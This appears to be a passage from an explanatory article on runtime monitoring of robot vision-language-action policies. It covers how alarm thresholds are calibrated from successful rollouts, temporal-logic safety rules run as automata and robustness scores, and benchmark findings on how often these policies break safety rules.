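# Runtime monitoring of learned robot policies: checking progress and safety during a task

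## What is a runtime monitor, and why does a learned robot policy need one?

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another system while it works and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. Engineers have long used monitors on software and machines, and in robotics they now also use them to watch learned policies. A learned policy is a neural network trained on data to choose a robot's movements from camera images and joint readings. It outputs a movement for every image it receives, even after a jar has slipped out of the gripper, and nothing in that output indicates the failure. The monitor has to detect the failure early enough for a person or another program to step in.

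The need for runtime monitors is becoming practical. The Reuters report *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a San Francisco company that is betting on humanoid robots to clean people's homes, which are cluttered and change from day to day.

### How a learned policy moves a robot

Many of today's general-purpose policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the jar and put it on the shelf", and outputs robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, trace the term to RT-2, a model that expressed robot actions as pieces of text. Developers start from a vision-language model (VLM), a general model that answers questions about images and does not itself move a robot, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. In the survey's notation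 the result is a probability distribution

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is what the policy receives at time $t$ (the images, the instruction and the positions of the robot's joints). The action chunk $A_t$ is the short sequence of $H$ future movements, from $a_t$ to $a_{t+H-1}$, that the policy predicts at once. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk before the policy predicts again. In the experiments of *FailureSpot* (2026), a paper on detecting VLA failures, the robot executes five of the 50 movements that the model π0 predicts before the next prediction. With the model OpenVLA, it executes each movement as it is predicted, one at a time. A rollout is a whole attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit.

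Most VLAs observe only the current time step, according to Kadam and Parsa, partly because processing long histories takes a lot of computing and partly because a policy that learns from histories may come to rely on details that merely coincide with the right movement. A monitor that keeps the history can detect that the robot has just tried the same grasp six times, which a policy that sees only the current time step cannot do.

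Training leaves a second gap. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual method, imitation learning. People demonstrate the task, often by remote control, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that it gives the demonstrator's movements the highest possible probability, that is, so that

$$-\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, \ell)$$

becomes small over the demonstrations, where $\ell$ is the instruction and $o_{\le t}$ everything observed up to time $t$. The sum rewards resemblance to the demonstrator, one movement at a time. It has no term for whether the lid ended up on the jar, and none for the glass standing next to it. (Some developers add a later stage of reinforcement learning, which does reward outcomes.) Small errors also feed on each other. A slightly wrong movement puts the arm where no demonstrator ever had it, the next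 prediction is worse for that reason, and over a long task the robot can drift a long way from anything it has data for.

### Why nobody can test or prove such a policy safe in advance

Learned policies can be capable and still fail partway through a task. *π0.7* (2026), the robotics company Physical Intelligence's announcement of its generalist VLA, describes a pair of industrial arms folding laundry, although the training data contained no laundry folding with that robot. The model's success rate matched that of expert human operators trying the task on those arms for the first time. When asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, the same model made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better with step-by-step spoken coaching.

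That unevenness is typical. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that an earlier model, π0.5, closed a jar in 87% of trials, took meat off a grill in all of them and fitted an object onto a square peg in none, though all three tasks were in its training. On tasks it had not seen, its success rate averaged 24%. On a low-cost real arm, *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) found success rates of 70–95% for moving a pen and 0–10% for sorting objects by color with every policy tested.

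Testing before release gives only limited assurance that a policy will work in deployment. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in a thousand rollouts, a tester needs about 3,000 rollouts without a failure, and the result covers only the conditions tested. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation (Agia, 2026), lists what can disrupt a VLA: the shape, position and look of objects, the lighting, the wording of the instruction, and incidental features of the surroundings. Agia concludes that designers may be unable to anticipate the resulting failures, and that a deployed robot will eventually meet a situation its training did not prepare it for, however large the dataset.

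Proof would be better than testing because it covers every case. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey what such proofs can currently do. Model checking, the classical technique for software, describes a system as a set of separate states and explores every possible execution. For a robot in a continuous world, there are too many states to explore this way. Reachability analysis instead computes a region that contains every state the system could reach from a given start, and checks that the region does not overlap with the unsafe states. The variant that computes such regions through the neural network itself has worked mostly in small simulations, such as those of quadrotors or simplified cars, and it needs an accurate model of how the system moves. Many of the tools also accept only fairly shallow networks of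 a simple type, whereas current robot policies use transformers and diffusion models, which are far larger and which the tools mostly cannot analyze. Researchers have begun to extend the methods to these models. But to prove anything about a jar in the kitchen, even a tool that could handle a network with billions of parameters would need a mathematical description of the kitchen and of how it turns into camera pixels.

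### From checking software to watching robots

Runtime monitoring checks a system's behavior against a specification, a precise statement of what must always, never or eventually happen. Manganaris and colleagues describe its origin as a lightweight alternative to model checking, which tries to prove that every possible execution meets the specification. A monitor examines only the current execution, so its work grows with the length of that execution rather than the number of possible ones. It can establish only that the run has been acceptable so far. Robotics took its formal languages for statements about time from the same tradition, chiefly linear temporal logic, which Pnueli introduced in 1977, and signal temporal logic, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004 for quantities that vary continuously, such as distance or force.

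Robotics also had its own form of monitoring, fault detection, in which a program compares sensor readings with a physical model's predictions or looks for known faults. Agia points out that model-based methods do not directly apply to policies that contain no such model, and that a list of known faults does not help with failures nobody foresaw. So when generalist policies arrived, researchers started to build monitors that need neither a physical model nor a list of faults. Some of these learn what successful rollouts look like, and others query a VLM. Manganaris and colleagues call the standards behind such monitors implicit specifications, in contrast to explicit ones written in logic. Monitors with implicit specifications have already run on real one-armed and two-armed robots. Manganaris and colleagues consider bringing the precision of explicit specifications to robots of that complexity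 to be still a goal for future research.

Both kinds fit one definition. Write $\tau_t = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t)$ for the rollout so far, meaning every state (in practice, every observation) and every action up to time $t$. A monitor is then a function

$$f(\tau_t) \in \{\text{acceptable}, \text{alarm}\}$$

that gives a fresh verdict at every step and never sees the future. Agia, whose formulation this is apart from the two labels, reads the verdict as a forecast: will the policy fail if it carries on? A monitor for a safety rule can answer an easier question, namely whether the robot has broken the rule already. Inside $f$ there is usually a number, a suspicion score that the monitor updates as the rollout proceeds, and the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold.

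### What a monitor may look for

Monitors differ most in what triggers an alarm. The trigger may be a broken safety rule, a lack of progress on the task, or a situation unlike the training data. These problems are easy to confuse because they often occur together in a bad rollout, but each can also occur alone.

Suppose a robot has one minute to close a jar and put it on a shelf without knocking anything off the counter, and its training data show glass jars in ordinary kitchens. In an ordinary kitchen, the robot screws on the lid and shelves the jar with twenty seconds to spare, but on the way its elbow knocks a drinking glass off the counter and onto the floor. The robot has completed the task on time in a familiar scene, but it has broken a safety rule. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, calls this unsafe success. Another benchmark, *SafeCasa* (2026), sorts every rollout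 into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. In one of the simulated kitchen benchmarks that *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) examined, 38–56% of successful rollouts violated at least one safety rule.

In the same kitchen, the jar's lid might instead sit crooked on its thread. The robot turns it, lets go, grips it and turns it again until the minute is up. Nothing has fallen and no image would look odd, but the task isn't getting done. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* lists such repetition loops among its failure types, along with unstable grasps. Agia describes another kind of failure, in which a policy confidently puts an object in the wrong place and each movement is consistent with the one before.

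Finally, suppose the jar is black ceramic, on a checkered cloth under a red lamp, and the training data contain nothing like it. The robot still closes and shelves it correctly. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar situations would have stopped this successful rollout, and Agia's experiments suggest that such false alarms are common. In a simulated task, two robots had to close boxes whose proportions lay outside the training range, and they still succeeded in 41% of rollouts. Three of the monitors tested compared embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a neural network represents an image or other input, with embeddings from earlier successes. All three raised an alarm in every successful rollout with unusual boxes. They also caught every failure, the fastest of them after 1.6 seconds on average, but a monitor that flags every unusual box will naturally flag the failures early. Unfamiliarity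 is better understood as a reason for suspicion than as a kind of failure, because whether it leads to harm depends on how the policy responds, which can't be determined from a measure of the scene alone.

### Measures of performance

Suppose a policy fails in 20 of 100 rollouts and succeeds in the other 80, and a monitor raises an alarm in 16 of the failures and 8 of the successes. The monitor's detection rate, the share of failed rollouts with an alarm, is 80%. Its false alarm rate, the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, is 10%. The detection rate can overstate how useful the monitor is, because an alarm in the last second of a failed rollout counts as much as one in the first.

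Detection time, the moment of the first alarm in a failed rollout, corrects for this. Agia's box task had a time limit of 24 seconds. With boxes of ordinary proportions, a VLM that watched the video and a program that checked whether successive action chunks agreed both detected every failure. The program took 7.2 seconds on average, while the VLM took 21.2, which left little time to intervene.

Accuracy is a poor summary of a monitor's performance when failures are rare. The monitor above classifies 88 of 100 rollouts correctly, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 80 correctly. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of successful rollouts that trigger no alarm. It is (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% for the monitor above and 50% for one that never raises an alarm. However, balanced accuracy does not measure the share of alarms that are real. In the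 example, 16 of 24 alarms are real. If the policy improved until only 2 rollouts in 100 failed, a monitor with the same rates would produce about six false alarms for each real one.

All of these figures depend on the threshold, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If failures score 9, 7 and 4 and successes score 5 and 2, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. *FailureSpot* reports two versions, one that ranks whole rollouts and one that ranks single moments within them, and the two are not comparable. A high AUROC also does not guarantee a useful alarm, because somebody still has to choose the threshold.

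"Failure" also needs a careful definition. In Agia's tests, a rollout fails if the task is incomplete at the time limit. Under that definition, an alarm when the drinking glass falls is a false alarm, because the jar reached the shelf. For a monitor of safety rules, it makes more sense to judge alarms by whether the robot broke the rule, and a monitor can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

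### Setting the threshold from successful rollouts

Conformal calibration is the most common way to choose a threshold with a stated error rate. Much of its appeal is that it needs only successful rollouts, since collecting failures on a real robot can damage the robot or the objects around it.

Suppose the robot has closed and shelved the jar successfully 19 times, and its owner will accept a false alarm in 10% of successful rollouts. We can take the highest suspicion score from each of the 19 rollouts, sort these peaks from smallest to largest, and use the 18th as the threshold. The monitor then raises an alarm as soon as a new rollout's score exceeds this threshold.

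The reason this works is a matter of ranks. If the new rollout is a success of the same kind as the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the joint order. It exceeds the threshold only if it comes 19th or 20th, and the chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%. The argument assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed or whether the score is any good. For $M$ successful rollouts and an allowed false alarm rate $\delta$, the position to take is

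$$\lceil (M+1)(1-\delta) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 rollouts and 10% this is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the formula gives a position larger than $M$, there are too few rollouts for the rate in question: 10% requires at least nine, and 5% at least 19.

Setting the threshold from each rollout's peak score, rather than from scores at single steps, prevents frequent false alarms. If each step of a good rollout had a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, more than 99% of good rollouts would trigger an alarm over 50 independent steps. The "+1" in the formula matters when data are scarce. With ten rollouts, the plain 90% mark is the ninth-lowest peak, which gives an actual false alarm rate of 2 in 11, or about 18%. The formula picks the tenth instead, which gives about 9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector without this correction, accordingly treats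 its stated error level as approximate. Several recent monitors, including those in *FailureSpot* and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), extend the method to a threshold that changes during the rollout, because a score that is normal while the robot is turning the lid may be alarming while it is only reaching for the jar.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch, and it holds only as long as new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts. The threshold also depends on the behavior in those calibration rollouts. Agia went through the successful simulated rollouts by hand and removed those with unacceptable behavior, such as jittery movement. If a rollout in which the robot closed the box but damaged its lids had stayed in the set, the threshold would have counted that damage as normal, and the monitor might have missed similar damage later.

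## How is a safety rule written so that a program can check it at every step?

A person decides in advance what an explicit rule forbids, so the rule does not depend on past rollouts as a threshold set from them does. Such a rule is hard to state precisely. "Do not lift the jar until it is closed" is clear enough for a person, but a version that a program can check must also specify which facts to look up, when to look them up, and whether a robot that never closes the jar has broken the rule.

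### From a sentence to a formula

The facts are predicates, yes-or-no statements about the scene. The jar rule needs two of them, on(jar, table) and closed(jar). At every step, a labeling function lists the predicates that are true, and this list is the monitor's only input. A rollout becomes a sequence of such lists, $\tau_0, \tau_1, \dots, \tau_H$. In a simulator, the labeling function can compute each predicate from exact positions and contacts. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks with written safety rules, uses the angle of the jar's hinge to decide whether the jar is closed, and counts the jar as upright while it tilts by no more than 30°. On a real robot, the function usually has to estimate the predicates from camera images, which is much harder.

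Ordinary logic combines predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if", but only for a single moment. Temporal logic adds operators that cover the rest of the run:

| Operator | What it requires from step $t$ on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always, $\mathbf{G}\,p$ | $p$ holds at every step up to the end | the jar is upright |
| eventually, $\mathbf{F}\,p$ | $p$ holds at one step at least | the jar stands on the shelf |
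| until, $p\ \mathbf{U}\ q$ | $q$ holds at some step, and $p$ at every step before it | the jar stays on the table until it is closed, and someone does close it |
| weak until, $p\ \mathbf{W}\ q$ | the same as until, or else $p$ holds to the end | the jar stays on the table unless and until it is closed |

Pnueli's original logic describes sequences that never end. It suits an example from Manganaris and colleagues, in which a robot must keep returning to two offices forever. A robot that puts away a jar eventually stops, so Peng and colleagues use a variant for finite sequences with the same operators.

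Everyday English has one word for both versions of "until", and the choice matters. With the strong version, somebody must close the jar before the run ends, so a robot that stands still throughout breaks the rule. With the weak version, standing still is fine. A safety rule usually needs the weak version, since an open jar left on the table may mean that the task has failed but spills nothing. Peng and colleagues write the rule for their jar tasks as

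$$\big(\text{on}(jar, table)\ \mathbf{W}\ \text{closed}(jar)\big) \wedge \mathbf{G}\,\text{intact}(jar),$$

where "intact" means upright and not dropped.

### Running the rule over a rollout

A program could check the formula by storing the whole rollout and going through it again at every step. It doesn't have to, because standard tools translate such formulas into finite automata. An automaton is a small machine that is always in one of a few states and changes state according to the predicates that are true at each step. The weak-until part of the jar rule needs three states:

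- Waiting. The jar has stayed on the table, and it is still open. If it closes, the automaton moves to "released". If it leaves the table open, the automaton moves to "violated".
- Released. The jar closed in time, and the rule no longer restricts the robot.
- Violated. The jar left the table while it was open.

No transition leads out of "released" or "violated". Here is a rollout in which the robot is too hasty:

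| Step | Event | On table | Closed | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the arm approaches | yes | no | waiting |
| 1 | the gripper takes hold of the jar | yes | no | waiting |
| 2 | the robot lifts the jar | no | no | violated |
| 3 | the robot shuts the lid in the air | no | yes | violated |
| 4 | the robot puts the jar back | yes | yes | violated |

The automaton raises an alarm at step 2. At step 4 the jar stands on the table with its lid shut, as it would after a correct run, so a check of only the final scene would miss the violation. If the robot had shut the lid at step 1, the automaton would have moved to "released", and lifting the jar at step 2 would have raised no alarm.

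The automaton's current state contains everything about the past that matters to the rule, so the monitor doesn't have to store earlier steps. It does one table lookup per rule at each step. Peng and colleagues build a separate automaton for each part of a rule before the robot starts moving, so an alarm also shows which part failed.

With the weak until, the automaton stays in "released" permanently after the lid has shut once, so the robot can open the jar again in mid-air without triggering a violation. A stricter formula, $\mathbf{G}(\neg\,\text{on}(jar, table) \rightarrow \text{closed}(jar))$, requires the jar to be closed whenever it is off the table. Both are fair readings of the English sentence, so someone has to choose between them.

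### Why "eventually" needs a deadline

The three states match the three verdicts a monitor can give on an unfinished run. The verdict is "false" if every possible continuation breaks the rule, "true" if every one satisfies it, and "not yet known" if the outcome still depends on what the robot does next.

A "never" rule can become false at any step, and the monitor detects the violation at that step. The rule can't become true until the run is over, because the next movement could always break it. An "eventually" rule becomes true as soon as the event happens, but it can't become false while the robot is still working. If a robot has fumbled with a lid for ten minutes, "the jar is eventually on the shelf" is still undecided, because the robot might yet put it there. *ManiGuard* uses only "always" and "weak until" formulas, so that every violation becomes final at a definite step.

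Some safety rules do need an "eventually", though. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, a set of safety monitors for simulated manipulation tasks, require that any object the robot releases comes to rest:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{released} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{settled}).$$

With the rule in this form, the monitor can't detect a violation until the last frame of the recording. Huang and colleagues therefore add a predicate called "timeout", which becomes true 100 steps (five seconds) after the release, and change the second half of the rule to $\neg\,\text{timeout}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{settled}$. The object now has to settle before the timeout, so the monitor can report success or failure no later than five seconds after the release.

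The length of the deadline is a judgment call. The settling times in the recordings tapered off with no natural gap, and 22% of the slowest cases never settled before the recording ended, so a longer deadline would only have delayed the verdict for those. A deadline is less helpful for a whole task, because a rule like "The jar is on the shelf within one minute" can't become false until the minute is up, when little can be done to save the task. To detect sooner that the robot isn't making progress, a monitor needs an estimate of progress.

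### What a literal formula gets wrong

A formula can look right on paper and still misjudge real rollouts. One of the templates in *SafeManip* requires a robot that has grasped an object to keep the grasp stable until it releases the object:

$$\mathbf{G}(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released})).$$

Huang and colleagues give three reasons they could not use the formula in this form. The strong until operator treats a recording as a violation if it ends while the robot is still holding the object correctly. If the object slips out of the gripper and lands on the counter, the signals can look like a release, so the formula can count the accident as a success. The contact signal also flickers, so a firm grasp can appear to end for a single frame.

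Two rules replaced the template. One uses a "weak until" operator to check that the object moves with the gripper for as long as the robot holds it. The other requires that whenever a grasp ends, the release is deliberate, meaning that the gripper is opening or something already supports the object. To allow for flicker, a lost grasp doesn't count if the object never left the gripper before the grasp resumed. The monitor also accepts a change in which object the robot holds only after the change has lasted five frames, or a quarter of a second. In the end, ten readable templates became 20 working rules over 52 predicates.

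An automaton that stays in the "violated" state forever is also poorly suited to longer tasks, because it gives no information about what happens after the first violation. Huang and colleagues pair each rule with a recovery condition, such as regaining a stable grasp. When the condition holds, the automaton restarts, so the monitor can count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

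### Measuring the margin

The automata so far treat a hand 11 cm away from the robot and a hand a meter away as equally safe. Signal temporal logic keeps the difference. Each predicate compares a measured quantity $\mu$ with a limit $c$, as in "distance ≥ 10 cm", and each temporal operator can carry a time window $[a,b]$. A formula then has a robustness score $\rho$, which is positive if the rollout satisfies the formula and negative if it breaks it. Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, a system that controls a robot arm through such formulas, give the standard rules for computing the score:

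| Formula | Robustness score |
|---|---|
| $\mu \ge c$ | $\mu - c$ |
| not $\varphi$ | the score of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ | the smaller of the two scores |
| $\varphi_1$ or $\varphi_2$ | the larger of the two scores |
| always $\varphi$ within $[a,b]$ | the smallest score of $\varphi$ in the window |
| eventually $\varphi$ within $[a,b]$ | the largest score of $\varphi$ in the window |

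To score "$\varphi_1$ until $\varphi_2$", the monitor takes, for each moment in the window, the smaller of $\varphi_2$'s score at that moment and $\varphi_1$'s lowest score before it. The rule's score is the largest of these values.

Suppose the rule is "always keep at least 10 cm from the hand", and at four successive steps the robot is 25, 18, 12 and 8 cm away. The score is

$$\rho = \min(25-10,\ 18-10,\ 12-10,\ 8-10) = \min(15,\ 8,\ 2,\ -2) = -2 \text{ cm}.$$

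The robot broke the rule, and at the worst moment it was 2 cm too close. A yes-or-no monitor would have reported no violation for the first three steps, while the running score fell from 15 to 8 to 2. A monitor could act on that warning if it could forecast the next value. A rule with "eventually" is scored by its largest margin, so "At some point, be at least 20 cm from the hand" gives max(5, −2, −8, −12) = 5 cm for the same four distances.

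The score of an "always" rule can only fall as new steps arrive, so a negative value is final. The score of an "eventually" rule can only rise, so a negative value may mean that the event has not happened yet. For example, "eventually grasp the jar" has a negative score from the first step until the robot grasps it, and this should not trigger an alarm. Torshizi and colleagues apply their alarm threshold only to lasting safety rules, such as avoiding collisions, and to predicates that signal a failure.

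The score keeps only the worst moment, so a robot that came 2 cm too close for an instant gets the same score as one that stayed there for a minute. Combining rules with "and" takes the smaller of their scores, but comparing, say, 2 cm with 5° of tilt makes no sense until a designer decides how many degrees are as serious as a centimeter.

### How often policies break the rules

Peng and colleagues used their automata to test current VLAs. *ManiGuard* has 200 base tasks in six groups: taking an object out of clutter, putting one into a drawer, unstacking, capping a container before carrying it, closing a jar before lifting it, and cleaning a dusty container before pouring food into it. Each task also has four variants with the same rule but a recolored target, a reworded instruction, moved objects or a different room. Each policy attempted all 1,000 scenarios three times, and additional experiments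 brought the total to more than 23,000 simulated rollouts. The monitors took their predicates directly from the simulator's state, without any learned component. They never intervened, so a robot could break a rule and still complete its task.

Four policies (π0, π0.5, GR00T N1.6 and SmolVLA) were fine-tuned on 40 demonstrations per task, all of them safe. On the unaltered tasks, the policies still broke a safety rule in 6–21% of their successful rollouts. Success rate was a poor predictor of safety. π0 completed 32.0% of tasks and π0.5 completed 31.8%, but π0 broke a rule in 23.8% of all its rollouts and π0.5 in 17.5%.

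For most kinds of task, the range of 6–21% understates how often successful rollouts broke a rule, because most of the successes came from simulated clutter tasks, where no policy broke one. If we exclude those tasks and recompute the share from the published counts, it is 20% for π0.5, 52% for π0, 76% for GR00T N1.6 and 92% for SmolVLA. These shares are based on small numbers, and SmolVLA had only 13 successes outside the clutter tasks. In the jar tasks, π0.5 broke a rule in 4 of its 25 successful rollouts and 26 of its 53 failed ones.

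Three of the policies also took the test without the extra training, and at first sight they looked safe. Between 78% and 83% of their rollouts broke no rule. But they completed at most 1.8% of the tasks, and in half to four-fifths of the apparently safe rollouts the robot never touched an object that mattered. A robot that does nothing satisfies every "never" rule. To correct for this, Peng and colleagues split the violation rate into two factors:

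$$\text{violation rate} = \text{share of rollouts with contact} \times \text{violation rate among those}.$$

For SmolVLA, the extra training raised the first factor from 33% to 89% and lowered the second from 51% to 42%. Violations became somewhat less frequent when it touched an object, but it touched far more objects, so its overall violation rate rose from 17% to 37%. For π0.5, the second factor fell much further, from 54% to 21%, and the overall rate fell too.

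Peng and colleagues then tested three of the policies on a real Franka arm, with 30 rollouts in each of 12 conditions that they had matched in simulation. The automata need the simulator's internal state, so a human operator judged these rollouts instead. The correlation between simulation and the real arm was 0.91 for success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. In the clutter task, the simulated monitor recorded no violations under any condition. On the real arm, when the target looked different or the objects had moved, the operator recorded violations in 17 of 30 rollouts with π0.5 and in 20 of 30 with π0.

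The cause of the mismatch is unclear. The simulated physics may tolerate errors that real physics would not, the real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and the operator may have applied a different standard from the automata. Twelve conditions is also a small sample for estimating a correlation. Even so, a violation rate from this simulator cannot be used to predict the rate on a real robot, and the experiment does not show how well an automaton monitor would work on one.

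### The same method on existing tasks

Peng and colleagues designed their tasks around the rules, whereas Huang and colleagues attached their 20 rules to 90 tasks from two established simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa365 (kitchens) and LIBERO (tabletops), and monitored seven policies. They also dealt with idle robots differently, by measuring safety as the number of violations per opportunity to break a rule. For the rule about released objects, there is one opportunity each time the robot lets go of something.

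Depending on the policy, 29–42% of the rollouts in RoboCasa365 broke at least one rule, compared with 3–27% in LIBERO. In LIBERO, the more successful policies were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations per opportunity. In RoboCasa365 the correlation was +0.66, from which Huang and colleagues conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe. That conclusion seems too strong to me, because the correlation was based on five policies and was not statistically significant. Their comparison within a single model is more convincing. Training GR00T N1.5 differently raised its success rate from 17.8% to 54.7%, but its violations per opportunity stayed between 0.049 and 0.055.

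Huang and colleagues also tested the monitor itself by running it on recordings of people operating the robots by remote control, where violations should be rare. In RoboCasa365, it flagged 0.73% of the rule checks, compared with 6.6% for the learned policies. A reviewer then looked at all 81 violations the monitor found in the recordings from both benchmarks, plus 19 cases it passed, and agreed with it every time. This is good evidence that the monitor raises few false alarms when it has perfect information about the scene, but 19 passed cases are too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

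### Why not put the rule in the instruction?

Because VLAs accept written instructions, a rule can also be given to the policy directly, without a monitor. Peng and colleagues trained versions of three policies with the rule included in the instruction, either in English or as a formula. This helped in the jar tasks. Among rollouts in which π0.5 touched a task object, the share without a violation rose from 61% to 74% with the English version and to 69% with the formula. In the stacking tasks, the same share fell from 70% to 62% with the English version and to 63% with the formula.

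Huang and colleagues added safety advice to the prompt of a version of GR00T N1.5 without retraining it. A short paragraph of advice lowered its success rate from 43.9% to 26.4%, and a detailed list of eight safety concerns lowered it to 6.9%. The violation rate fell only slightly, from 71.8% to 69.4% and 65.1% respectively. They consider this result exploratory, but together with the stacking tasks it suggests that current policies don't reliably follow a rule just because it is in their instructions.

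### Who writes the rules

Experts wrote the formulas in both benchmarks. Huang and colleagues drew on the US workplace safety agency's technical manual and on the US Food Code, which covers hygiene in restaurants and shops. To keep the number of rules manageable, they wrote rules for properties, such as "raw" or "fragile", and catalogued 262 kinds of objects and fixtures with 60 such properties. A rule about raw food then applies to chicken, fish and any new item labeled "raw".

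Experts can't write a formula for every instruction that a household might give, so *STeP* uses a VLM to write them. From the instruction and an image, the VLM writes a single formula in signal temporal logic for the whole task, using only predicates from a fixed library so that the monitor can evaluate it. The formula separates rules that apply throughout, such as avoiding an obstacle, from goals that the robot should reach in order. If the robot breaks a rule, the monitor sends the VLM the rule, the time and the margin, and the VLM plans again. On 49 combinations of a task and a constraint, the system completed the task safely in 80% of cases, compared with 14% for SmolVLA. *STeP* also includes a motion planner that steers toward higher robustness scores, so the 80% doesn't measure how accurately the VLM translates instructions.

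Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, give the language model a narrower job. It lists hazards, and templates that people have written supply the rules. The result is a safety contract with three kinds of condition. Invariants must hold in every state, guards must hold before a particular action starts, and abort conditions stop the robot at once. For a robot carrying hot coffee, an invariant might be that the cup is upright, a guard that the person is awake before the robot hands it over, and an abort condition that a child is within half a meter. In temporal logic, all three are "always" formulas:

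$$\mathbf{G}\,\varphi, \qquad \mathbf{G}(\text{action starts} \rightarrow g), \qquad \mathbf{G}\,\neg\alpha.$$

None of them contains an "eventually", so the monitor can detect a violation without a deadline.

The language model checks the command, the surroundings and the person in turn, each for four types of hazard: physical, psychological, operational, and those arising from the action's outcome. A second component matches each hazard to a template, and a fixed procedure then decides what to do with the command. It rejects the command if a severe hazard can't be prevented. If no template fits a hazard, or if critical information is missing, it refers the matter to a person. Otherwise it authorizes the command, fills the templates with the actual objects, and checks the robot's plan against the resulting contract. While the robot works, a monitor checks guards and abort conditions before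 each action, and invariants and abort conditions after it. After any violation, the robot halts and accepts no further actions.

Obi and colleagues tested the decision procedure on 230 commands. It authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier systems that rely on constraints alone, SELP and RoboGuard, authorized 26% and 39% of the unsafe commands. The procedure did less well on ambiguous commands, asking for clarification only 28% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-4o with a simple prompt. These figures measure only the decision whether to start a task. For the runtime monitor, Obi and colleagues report only the qualitative result that the invariants were useful in trials on a real robot.

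Their monitor also checks less often than the automata in the two benchmarks. It runs only between actions, so if the coffee spills halfway through "carry the cup to the sofa", the monitor won't detect the spill until the robot has finished carrying the cup. This suits robots that follow a plan made of named actions. A VLA outputs only movements, so a guard such as "before picking up the cup" needs a way to detect that a pick-up has begun. Huang and colleagues wrote such detectors. Their pick-up detector triggers when an empty gripper is within 5 cm of an object and has been approaching it for ten steps in a row.

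### When the rule is missing or wrong

If nobody has written a rule for a hazard, the monitor can't detect it and may record an unsafe rollout as safe. In *ManiGuard*'s dusty-container tasks, the safety rule forbids the robot to touch or drop the food, but only the task's goal requires it to clean the container first. A robot that pours food into a dirty container therefore fails the task, but the monitor records the rollout as safe. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a safe verdict means only that the robot broke none of the rules they had encoded.

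The definition of a predicate can also leave gaps. The collision rule in *SafeManip* ignores any contact that lasts a second or less, to tolerate harmless grazes, and it doesn't consider force. If a robot's elbow knocks a glass off the counter, the contact may last a fraction of a second, in which case the rule would not register it.

The opposite error is to write a rule that nobody could follow. The hygiene rule in *SafeManip* forbids a robot that has touched raw food from touching anything clean until it has been sanitized. But the simulator offers no way to sanitize a gripper, and in many of the kitchen tasks raw food is already in contact with boards and plates, so a policy can break the rule even when it does exactly what the demonstrators did. Huang and colleagues attribute these violations to the benchmark rather than to the policies.

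Using a language model to write the formula adds the risk of mistranslation. "Only lift the jar if it is closed" should become $\mathbf{G}(\text{lifted} \rightarrow \text{closed})$. If the model reverses the arrow and writes $\mathbf{G}(\text{closed} \rightarrow \text{lifted})$, the monitor raises an alarm when the robot properly closes the jar on the table, but not when it lifts an open jar. The reversed formula would pass a syntax check because it is grammatical and uses only approved predicates. Even in the released files of *ManiGuard*, the letter U stands for weak until, although it normally stands for strong until. This doesn't harm its monitors, since both versions become irreparably false at the same step. But a program that evaluated the formula at the end of the run and read U as strong until would report a violation whenever the robot had left the jar alone.

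Obi and colleagues' templates reduce the risk of mistranslation, because the language model doesn't write the logic itself. The model can still miss a hazard, and the contract then has no rule for it. When the model identifies a hazard that no template covers, the system asks the user to create a new template, so someone with no training in safety engineering may write the rule.

Engineers can test each new formula on recorded rollouts before relying on it. Recordings of good behavior, like the human demonstrations that Huang and colleagues used, reveal rules that are reversed or too strict. To find rules that are too lenient, engineers also need recordings of bad behavior, such as a rollout in which the robot closes the jar, lifts it and opens it again in the air, and they have to think of such a case before they can record it.

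## How does a monitor turn camera images into the facts a rule needs?

At every step, the automaton for the jar rule looks up whether the jar is on the table and whether it is closed. But a kitchen robot's camera images are only grids of color values, and no single value means "closed", "held" or "near".

The monitors in the simulated benchmarks read these facts from the simulator's internal state. Huang and colleagues keep this step in a separate module, so adding another benchmark requires a new module but no changes to the rules. A real robot needs a similar module that works from camera images, and the module's output will sometimes be wrong.

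Even rare errors cause trouble. Suppose a program judges correctly in 99.9% of frames whether the jar is upright, and its errors are independent. One minute at 20 frames per second gives 1,200 frames, so the chance of at least one false "not upright" is

$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%,$$

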